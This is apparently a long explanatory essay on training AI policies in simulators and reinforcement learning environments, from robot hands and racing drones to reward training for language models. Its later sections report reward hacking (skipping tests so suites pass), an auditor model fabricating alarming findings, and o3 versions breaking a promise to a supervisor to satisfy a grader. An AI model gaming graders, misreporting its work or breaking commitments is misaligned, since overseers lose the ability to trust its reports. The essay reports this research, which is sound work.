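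1. Engineers build a simulator and estimate each physical property, such as friction, mass or delay.
2. They choose a range around each estimate.
3. At the start of every attempt, the computer draws a random value from each range.
4. The policy attempts the task without access to those values and earns a reward for success.
5. Over many attempts, training strengthens the actions that succeed across the ranges.
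6. The engineers load the finished policy onto the real machine.

Consider a robot that holds a cube between two fingertips. Each finger presses with force F, and friction can support a weight of up to 2μF, where μ (mu) is higher for surfaces that grip better. To hold a cube of mass m against gravity g, the fingers need

F ≥ m·g / (2μ)

In a single simulator where the cube has a mass of 90 grams and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.75, a grip force of 0.59 newtons is enough to hold the cube. If a tight grip makes the cube harder to turn, training will push the policy towards that minimum. The policy will then drop a real cube with a μ of 0.6, because that cube needs 0.74 newtons.

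If the mass varies from 36 to 158 grams, the range OpenAI's training reached for the Rubik's cube, and μ varies from 0.5 to 1, the force needed ranges from 0.18 to 1.55 newtons. A policy that always uses the same force has to use 1.55 newtons, nearly nine times what the lightest cube with the best grip requires. It will rarely drop a cube but may struggle to turn one. A policy with memory can start with a firm grip, observe how the cube moves and then adjust.

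The policy that Akkaya and colleagues trained adapted in this way. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. Another network could predict from the contents of that memory, with more than 80 per cent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult because a range that is too narrow may exclude the real machine, while one that is too wide may keep the policy from succeeding often enough to learn. OpenAI therefore automated the choice. Training starts from the measured values with no variation. The program repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range, such as the heaviest cube so far, and counts the policy's successes. It widens the range by a small step if the average number of successes is above an upper threshold,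 and narrows it if the average is below a lower one.

OpenAI tested this on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one requested position after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Ranges used in training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
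|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With equal training time, the hand-chosen ranges gave a slightly better result in simulation but a much worse one in reality. A high score in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a policy will transfer. A policy that does transfer may also perform worse later. One from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when OpenAI ran it again after changing the equipment.

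### The Rubik's cube

A conventional program worked out how to solve the Rubik's cube, and the hand had to carry out the moves. The simulator modelled the hand's joints and some of its tendons, and it represented the cube as 26 pieces with 66 degrees of freedom in total. The researchers corrected the simulated hand using recordings of the real one's joint movements, but they matched the simulated cube to the real one only roughly. Training used no real photographs and took several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 CPU cores.

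In each of ten trials, the hand had to complete 43 steps: 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed all of them in two trials and at least half in six. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the position of its faces. When the cameras had to supply that information as well, the hand got at least halfway in two trials and never finished. It could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or when someone poked it with a plush giraffe. It had not encountered any of these conditions in training, but the researchers did not measure how often it succeeded under them.

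### Racing drones

To train Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues measured their simulator's errors instead of randomising the drone's physical properties. The simulator calculated propeller thrust, air resistance, the falling battery voltage and the behaviour of the motor controller. The researchers trained the policy for 50 minutes on one workstation, then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while an external camera system recorded its true position. They used these flights to estimate the errors in the simulated forces and in the drone's own estimate of its position, then added these errors to the simulator and continued training.

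Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track beforehand. It won 15 of 25 races, and its best time was half a second faster than any of theirs. In four of its ten defeats it collided with the opponent, in four it hit a gate, and in two it was slower.

The researchers also tested several methods in simulations with more realistic air resistance, sensor errors or both. Neither a policy trained with domain randomisation nor a classical controller following the fastest possible path could complete a lap. The comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had learned from real flights. The other methods did better when they could also use the measured sensor errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

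A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking systems, which ruled out Swift's approach. Bahnam and colleagues instead varied every physical property of their simulated drone, in most cases by 40 to 50 per cent. Their policy had only three layers of 64 units and set the motors directly, 500 times a second. It relied on one camera and a set of motion sensors. After each repair, the researchers corrected their estimate of the camera's angle by comparing where the gates appeared in images from a real flight with where they should have appeared.

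Their drone, MonoRace, won the time trial and then knocked out three human world champions. The official results give no finishing time for any of the three in those races, or for MonoRace in the final, presumably because of crashes. But MonoRace's semi-final time of 16.59 seconds was well ahead of the best human time in the knockout rounds, 19.14 seconds. The simulator had predicted lap times accurately but crashes less well, because it did not model errors in the position estimates from the camera.

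The fastest policy had trained with narrower ranges for several properties than the most reliable one. This fits the example of the cube, though the two policies also had different rewards. MonoRace came third in a race between four autonomous drones after flying into another team's drone, which it could not detect. *SkyDreamer* (2025) adds that MonoRace needs an accurate map of the track, rectangular gates of known size, a precisely calibrated camera and hand-tuned software to estimate its position.

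The best pilots are still more reliable than autonomous drones. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that beat professionals in an arena with tracking equipment but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. In January 2026 the human world champion Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute five races to four. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* reports that the institute's team had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship. But in the deciding race, according to DroneDJ (2026), the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, says Kim was waiting for the drone to make a mistake. Human pilots often keep flying after a crash, which Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained Swift to do.

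### Plasma, walking and table tennis

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network took 92 measurements as input and adjusted the coils' voltages 10,000 times a second.

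The simulator calculated how the coils, the plasma and the metal vessel affect one another. It simplified conditions inside the plasma, so the researchers varied those conditions within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also added sensor noise and power supply delays, and steered training away from situations where they did not trust the simulator. The policy then ran on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once, and in one test the typical error in the position of the plasma's edge was under a centimetre. Each experiment lasted a few seconds at most.

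Similar methods have helped walking robots. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich found the motors of their four-legged robot, ANYmal, difficult to describe with equations. They instead trained a network to predict each motor's force, using over a million samples recorded from the robot's 12 joints in less than four minutes of real movement. They then added the network to their simulator and trained a policy there that ran the real robot at 1.5 metres a second, 25 per cent faster than its previous record.

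Boston Dynamics, which Irpan had used as a counterexample, added reinforcement learning to the walking software of its robot dog Spot in 2024. In March 2025 the company Figure trained a walking policy on thousands of simulated humanoids with varied physical properties, then ran it on ten real ones without adjusting it for each. Keen's Atari policies, by contrast, scored lower when run on a second robot. A walking robot can correct a slightly misplaced foot on its next step, whereas a small timing error in *Pong* loses the ball. Training walking policies in simulation also now takes little compute. In December 2025 Younggyo Seo and colleagues at Amazon trained policies for humanoids in 15 minutes on a single GPU.

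Athletic movements expose more of the simulator's errors. In 2025 Tairan He and colleagues recorded a real humanoid robot attempting jumps and other moves it had learned in simulation. They used the recordings to train a second network to correct the simulator, then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator. For the real robot, they corrected only the ankles, because correcting every joint would have required far more data.

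In table tennis, a robot also faces an opponent. David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at DeepMind built a robot arm that played 29 people in 2024 and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players but lost to all the advanced ones. The simulator modelled the robot and the flight and bounce of the ball, but not the opponent. The position, speed and spin of the incoming balls came from shots that people had hit in real games. The researchers added more shots after each round of testing, until they had about 14,000.

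In August 2025 Zhi Su and colleagues at Berkeley reported a humanoid robot that exchanged up to 106 consecutive table tennis shots with a person. A conventional program predicted the ball's path using external cameras, and a policy trained in simulation controlled the robot's body. A long rally is easier than a match because the person is not trying to win the point.

### Where the method has struggled

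In 2019, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester listed nine challenges for real-world reinforcement learning. Simulators help much more with some of these challenges than with others.

| Challenge | How far a simulator helps |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of past behaviour | Supplies new experience, if the records are good enough to build one |
| Very little experience on the real machine | Supplies most of the practice |
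| Many continuous measurements and controls | Makes long training affordable, as for the robot hand |
| Safety limits | Makes early mistakes harmless, but gives no guarantee about the real machine |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Allows practice under varied conditions |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Hardly helps, because somebody still has to define the reward |
| Operators who want explanations | Allows tests of a policy, but does not explain its choices |
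| Decisions in real time | Moves slow training to another computer, so the machine runs only the finished policy |
| Long or unknown delays | Allows practice with delays that engineers anticipate |

Some of these systems are too complicated or individual to simulate accurately. Each large building, for example, has its own pumps, chillers and pattern of use. Without an accurate simulator, a controller cannot make millions of mistakes before it starts work. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained controllers for two commercial cooling systems using records of how each building had run, together with carefully limited experiments. The controllers reduced energy use by about 9 per cent in one system and 13 per cent in the other.

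OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on the robot hand, said a lack of data had held the research back. The team could generate thousands of years of simulated practice, so it presumably lacked realistic and varied tasks rather than hours of training. A robot that folds laundry or makes coffee has to handle soft cloth, liquids and thousands of unfamiliar objects, and engineers would have to model all of them in the simulator.

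Other developers have gone back to training on real robots. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. The robots learned first from human demonstrations, then from corrections and their own attempts. Practice more than doubled the rate at which they completed some of the hardest tasks. People had to demonstrate the tasks, correct the robots and judge the results, none of which a game would have required.

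### Driving

Driving is harder still, because other people are part of the environment and mistakes can kill them. In his 2019 interview with The Verge, Chollet argued that if deep learning could generalise, cars able to drive anywhere would have existed in 2016. He said that millions of training situations were not enough for a single network to learn to drive safely. According to him, the most advanced cars relied mainly on models that engineers had written by hand and used deep learning to interpret the sensors.

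His description of the technology is out of date. By the end of 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was selling driverless rides in five American urban areas. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by that September. Waymo estimates that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places. In December the company described a system in which large networks, trained together, turn sensor data into a planned path, and a separate layer of software then checks that path.

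Chollet's point about data has held up better. Waymo needed far more driving than any person does, and it still limits its service to areas it has prepared for. It also relies heavily on simulation. By 2021 its software had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulators, where engineers can replay a near miss with different speeds or positions.

Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo tested the value of practice in simulation in 2022. They trained one policy to imitate human drivers, using more than 100,000 miles of recordings. A second policy combined imitation with trial and error in simulation, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In the most difficult situations, the second policy had over 38 per cent fewer safety failures than the first. Imitation works well for ordinary driving, but recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of how to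 get out of dangerous situations.

Self-play has produced good drivers without recordings of human driving, at least in simulation. In 2025 Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple let copies of a policy drive 1.6 billion kilometres among themselves. The policy then beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. Lane markings and traffic rules probably helped, since they supply many of the conventions drivers need, whereas self-taught Hanabi players have to invent their own. However, the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so it did not have to find them with cameras.

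Rare events still cause problems on real roads. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars sent its staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic. The same month, the company recalled its software after cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo has since described a world model that can generate unusual scenes for practice, such as a tornado, but a person still has to think of requesting them.

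### Whether building the simulator is the harder part

The April 2020 essay *When to Assume Neural Networks Can Solve a Problem* says that designing a simulation is often much harder than using it to find an answer. It allows for exceptions and predicts that more problems will become solvable as physics simulators improve.

Board games are clear exceptions. A programmer can write the rules of Go in an afternoon, but AlphaGo Zero's longest run took 40 days. The remark fits Swift better, because its 50 minutes of training depended on detailed models of aerodynamics, batteries and motor control. It also fits the tokamak, whose simulator drew on decades of plasma physics. Driving may be the strongest example, because a complete simulator would have to reproduce how people behave.

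The Rubik's cube is a mixed case. The researchers modelled the cube only roughly and spent months training a policy to cope with the model's errors. Domain randomisation can therefore replace some of the work of building an accurate simulator with computation, but only if the variations include something close to what the real machine will do. Varying friction, for example, would not have prepared MonoRace for a cable that spoiled its camera images.

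The successful projects shared several conditions. Equations or a modest amount of recorded data described the main forces well enough. A program could compute success from quantities in the simulator, such as the distance to the next gate or the position of the plasma's edge. Feedback came within seconds, and engineers could test the policy on a real machine without endangering anyone. Other people either had little effect on the task or, as in table tennis, affected it in ways that recordings could represent.

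Irpan's 2018 list of what makes reinforcement learning easier included plentiful experience, a simplified task and a reward that the agent cannot cheat. For physical machines, developers must also be able to find out where the simulator is wrong, a requirement that games meet automatically. Hwangbo's team could do this by recording a robot's motors for four minutes, but no recording that short could capture everything a pedestrian might do.

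## Giving code, mathematics and office work the features of a game

Developers do not have to simulate the physical world to train an agent for work that already takes place inside a computer. They can copy a real program, let the agent change it, run the program's tests and restore the original in seconds. This is why Togelius and colleagues, in NYU Tandon's summary, treat programming as a kind of game. Mathematics has similar advantages when a computer can check the proofs. Most office work has neither exact rules nor a score, so people have to supply both.

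### Learning from eight attempts

A language model is a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and a finished answer corresponds to a finished game. *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* improves this policy as follows:

1. Developers collect tasks with results that a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code with tests.
2. The model makes several separate attempts at one task, with enough randomness that they differ.
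3. The program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*.
5. The weights change so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
6. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give its formula for the advantage of attempt i, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is

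Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) or about 0.43, gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other results.

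| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The group average replaces v, the expected result in AlphaGo's policy gradient, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate it. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes a mistake that didn't affect the result, training reinforces the mistake too.

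A group in which all attempts succeed or all fail has no effect on the weights. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group 92 per cent of the time, so the method works only if the model already has some ability, which it gets from pretraining on human text. AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random play produces a winner, whereas random tokens almost never produce a proof or a working program.

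The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version called R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to trial and error, without training on worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek checked the answers and their format with simple rules rather than a neural network, which the model might have learned to exploit.

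R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of the compute for its pretraining. They add that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that most training compute now goes into reinforcement learning environments.

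### How the gains grow with compute

In Neumann and Gros's board games, ratings rose steadily with compute until play was nearly perfect. A pass rate cannot rise above 100 per cent, and Khatri and colleagues found that it often levels off much earlier. They describe it with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. The model has made half of its possible gain when C equals C_mid, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 1, the model makes three-quarters of the gain by three times C_mid and nine-tenths by nine times C_mid.

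Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the method, and some methods that did best with little compute had lower ceilings. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

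In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess, where they could control everything the model had learned beforehand. Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, first learned to predict moves in human games, then trained on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. Finally, the models practised puzzles by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 for any mistake.

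Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised a model's score by a roughly constant amount, which was larger for models with more pretraining. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning also grew with total compute, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million weights. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives both straight-line and S-shaped laws from a simplified theory, but only as approximations over a limited range of compute. A straight line over a short range therefore does not rule out scores levelling off at higher compute.

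Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often compare pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 does. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts at a problem has a pass@16 of 99 per cent. Training can raise its pass@1 from 25 to 90 per cent without enabling it to solve any problem it could not solve before.

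In Shen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles that models solved in one attempt (pass@1), but the share that larger models solved within 16 attempts (pass@16) barely changed. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made the model more likely to choose correct moves it had almost never made before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the models consistent, but further pretraining was often a better use of compute for solving more puzzles within 16 attempts.

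### A proof checker as the rules of a game

A *proof checker* is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean is one of the most widely used. When proving is treated as a game, the statement to prove and the facts already available form the position, and a proof step is a move. Lean rejects illegal moves, and the player wins when nothing remains to prove.

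For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, a prover starts from n = 2k and must show that n² is twice some whole number. It can replace n with 2k, then propose 2k² as the whole number. Lean can then confirm by algebra that (2k)² = 2 × 2k². Nobody has to read the proof to compute the final score, which is as definite as the result of a chess game.

Proving theorems in Lean differs from playing chess in two important ways. A prover has no opponent that improves along with it, so developers have to find problems of suitable difficulty. Somebody must also translate each problem into Lean, and Lean cannot check whether the translation expresses what the mathematician meant. For the natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a careless translation of a problem with subtraction may turn a true statement into a false one.

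DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, dealt with both difficulties by producing problems in bulk. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, including different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, so even a wrong translation could provide practice. Its network then learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its search. When a problem was especially hard, AlphaProof generated many variations of it and trained on those before returning to the original.

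AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants fully solved. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

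Two years later, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was 17 million lines of Lean. People would take years to check such a proof line by line, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

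These proofs show how valuable an exact checker is, but they are weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do alone, because Claude had also learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics and Alpöge guided its approach for much of the work. A checker can reward a model during training, reject its mistakes while it searches, and convince other people that the finished proof is correct.

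### How people build an environment for office work

Suppose a developer wants an agent to find invoices that a company has paid twice and ask the suppliers for refunds. The task needs a written instruction and a set of records. An expert bookkeeper might prepare 400 invoices that include three duplicate payments and two legitimate repeat orders that look like duplicates.

The agent also needs software to work in. The developer builds copies of an accounting program and an email system, so that no real supplier gets a message and every attempt starts from the same records. These copies need to match the originals only in ways that affect the task, but an agent trained on them may mishandle a warning that appears only in the real program.

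The grader then inspects the result. A program can confirm that the agent flagged the three duplicates and nothing else, and that it sent three emails to the right addresses. It cannot easily judge whether the emails were clear and polite, so the bookkeeper writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, and a language model uses it to score the emails. Before training starts, someone should try the task to check that good work scores well and bad work does not.

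Better feedback usually takes more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that scoring only the final result takes little compute but gives the model little guidance. Networks that judge intermediate steps give more guidance, but running them takes additional compute. The bookkeeper could award points for an intermediate step such as opening the right records, although an agent might then learn to open records without using them.

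*The data black hole at the center of AI* illustrates the human effort involved with job advertisements from the data companies Mercor and Surge, which seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or prepare market research. Patel puts the revenue of companies that supply expert data and environments at billions of dollars a year, and expects it to reach tens of billions soon. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

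### Whether the labels are still unlimited

Once an environment exists, a model can attempt its tasks as often as the developer can afford, and every attempt gets a label. But the number of tasks is limited. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, each training step used 48 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. Using more compute meant repeating the same 53,000 or so problems, whereas AlphaZero used extra compute to generate new games.

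Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. An opponent in self-play improves along with the agent, but the invoice task does not get any harder. When a model solves it 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of its groups of eight attempts will contain only successes. Those groups have no effect on the weights, so the developer needs a harder task.

If, for example, an expert charges $100 an hour and needs ten hours to write and test a task, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million. If the model attempts each task 1,000 times, the human work costs $1 per label, and another 1,000 attempts at each would halve that. But the extra labels would be much less useful if the model had already mastered most of the tasks.

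The number of tasks a model needs depends on the skill. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes models that practised on ordinary chat requests while another network scored their answers. After practice on 1,000 requests, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6 to 76.4, and 5,000 requests brought it only to 79.2. Its score for the quality of open-ended answers rose from 34.8 with 1,000 requests to 61.2 with 5,000 and showed no sign of levelling off. The larger sets also involved longer training, so some of that gain may have come from extra compute rather than more varied requests. But the result suggests relatively few tasks can bring out an ability the model mostly has, while learning to write well for many kinds of reader requires more.

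Developers can have models write some of the tasks, as with AlphaProof's variations. In a 2025 method called Self-play SWE-RL, a model inserts bugs, each defined by tests, into real programs and learns to repair them. This restores part of the advantage of self-play, because a better model can insert bugs that are harder to find. Having models write tasks works best where a program can confirm that each new task makes sense. A model could invent thousands of invoice tasks, but a bookkeeper would still have to check whether they resembled real accounts.

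The claim about labels therefore holds for attempts but not for tasks. Models can generate many coding and mathematics tasks themselves, but people have to define what counts as good office work, and each new kind of job takes more of their time.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

A grader checks for evidence that the agent has done the task, but the agent may be able to produce that evidence without doing the task. Doing this is called *reward hacking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks difficult tests to be skipped. The test suite then reports no failures, although the program still does not work.

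Training can turn a rare trick of this kind into a habit. Suppose a model skips the tests in 1 per cent of its attempts at a programming task, which always earns a reward of 1. Its other attempts are honest, and 10 per cent of those earn the same reward. The average reward is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109. Before scaling, the average advantage is therefore 0.891 for skipping the tests and −0.009 for an honest attempt. Each update makes the trick more common, until the model hardly ever tries to solve the task.

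*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four small environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Graders that are language models are more vulnerable to such tricks. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They rewarded it first for how concerning its findings were, and later for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

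Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and choose the better one, a method that was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. After these changes, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Designing the reward carefully can therefore solve a particular problem, but Rosu and Wang found a design that worked only after two others had failed.

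The opponent that tricked KataGo into passing early showed that Go has loopholes too. But the rules of Go define what winning means, so a player who finds a strange way to win has still won. A bookkeeping grader only estimates whether the accounts are in order, so a high score obtained in a strange way may be worthless to the company.

### Side effects of rewarding the right answer

Even an accurate grader can change behaviour that it does not measure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that an observer can identify from the model's answers, the equation is

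ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where T is the average level of the trait and s is its level in a particular answer. The factor ω (omega) is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when ω and s tend to be high together.

Suppose that both of the correct attempts among the eight, and two of the six wrong ones, contain flattery of the user. A training step makes each correct attempt 1.3 times as likely and each wrong one 0.9 times as likely. The share of attempts with flattery rises from 50 per cent to (2 × 1.3 + 2 × 0.9)/8, or 55 per cent. This increase of five percentage points equals the covariance, even though the grader checked only the answers.

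Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that practised multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D. The share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across training runs, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model on 512 other questions. Over 100 updates, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. Each estimate requires the updated model, because it takes answers from the model before an update and compares how likely the old and updated versions are to give them. The equation is therefore better suited to monitoring training than to predicting its effects years ahead.

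### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* and distinguish it from reward hacking, which does not require any representation of a grader. A model that always skips difficult tests, for example, may be following a fixed habit. A reward-seeker acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards, so it may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

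This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because developers usually try to reward what they want. Højmark and colleagues' longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a test by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that separates seeking reward from doing what developers want. The researchers wrote fictional documents, such as news articles and textbooks, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies' behaviour differed in line with what their graders supposedly rewarded.

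In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could only finish its programming task by using it. The researchers ran the test on versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke its promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
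|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also used harmless preferences in programming style, such as which of two kinds of loop to write. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents instead set users against leaders, the results changed much less. Reinforcement learning had evidently made the model more sensitive to graders rather than to authority in general.

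To check the method, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This supports the measure, since a model trained to cheat for reward should be more sensitive to what earns it.

The effect may not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 and o3 are different models, trained for different amounts on different mixes of tasks, so the two results do not identify the cause.

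Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on 3 December 2026, aims to find such causes. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One possible pressure is task variety. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposed that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

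Suppose a model receives 10,000 updates. If they all come from one environment, every update can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly across 100 environments, only about 100 updates can reinforce each local trick, but all 10,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader will reward. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking needed more varied training to become dominant when it was rarer at the start.

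More variety would probably have helped in CoinRun, because moving the coin during training would have penalised agents that only ran to the right. But adding environments does not distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that does what its developers intend, because a reward-seeker that correctly judges what its grader rewards scores well in all of them. To tell the two apart, developers would need cases in which the grader rewards behaviour they did not intend.

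### World models as a supply of environments

World models might reduce the work of building environments by hand. Earlier, DeepMind used XLand to produce billions of tasks, but people had programmed the objects and physics. The company's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a three-dimensional world from a written description as short as "a warehouse with a spill on the floor". The world runs at 24 frames a second and responds as the user moves around.

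Genie's worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. That memory is several times longer than Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds, but much shorter than most games. DeepMind also acknowledged that agents could perform only a narrow range of actions, and that Genie had trouble simulating several independent characters and could not reproduce real places accurately.

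Small errors matter more in long tasks. If a world model had a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in each second, a one-minute task would be free of mistakes 55 per cent of the time, and a ten-minute task only about once in 400 attempts. A robot might learn something useful from a minute of walking around a generated warehouse, but a bookkeeping agent needs an invoice to show the same amount an hour later, which ordinary software easily guarantees.

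A generated world also has no score. DeepMind described how SIMA 2 could practise, including in worlds made by Genie, while Gemini set tasks and estimated rewards. That removes most of the human work, but the agent can then exploit mistakes in both the world and Gemini's reward estimates. Vedder instead expects robots to learn in traditional simulators that engineers would base on real scenes.

### Silver's bet and the big world hypothesis

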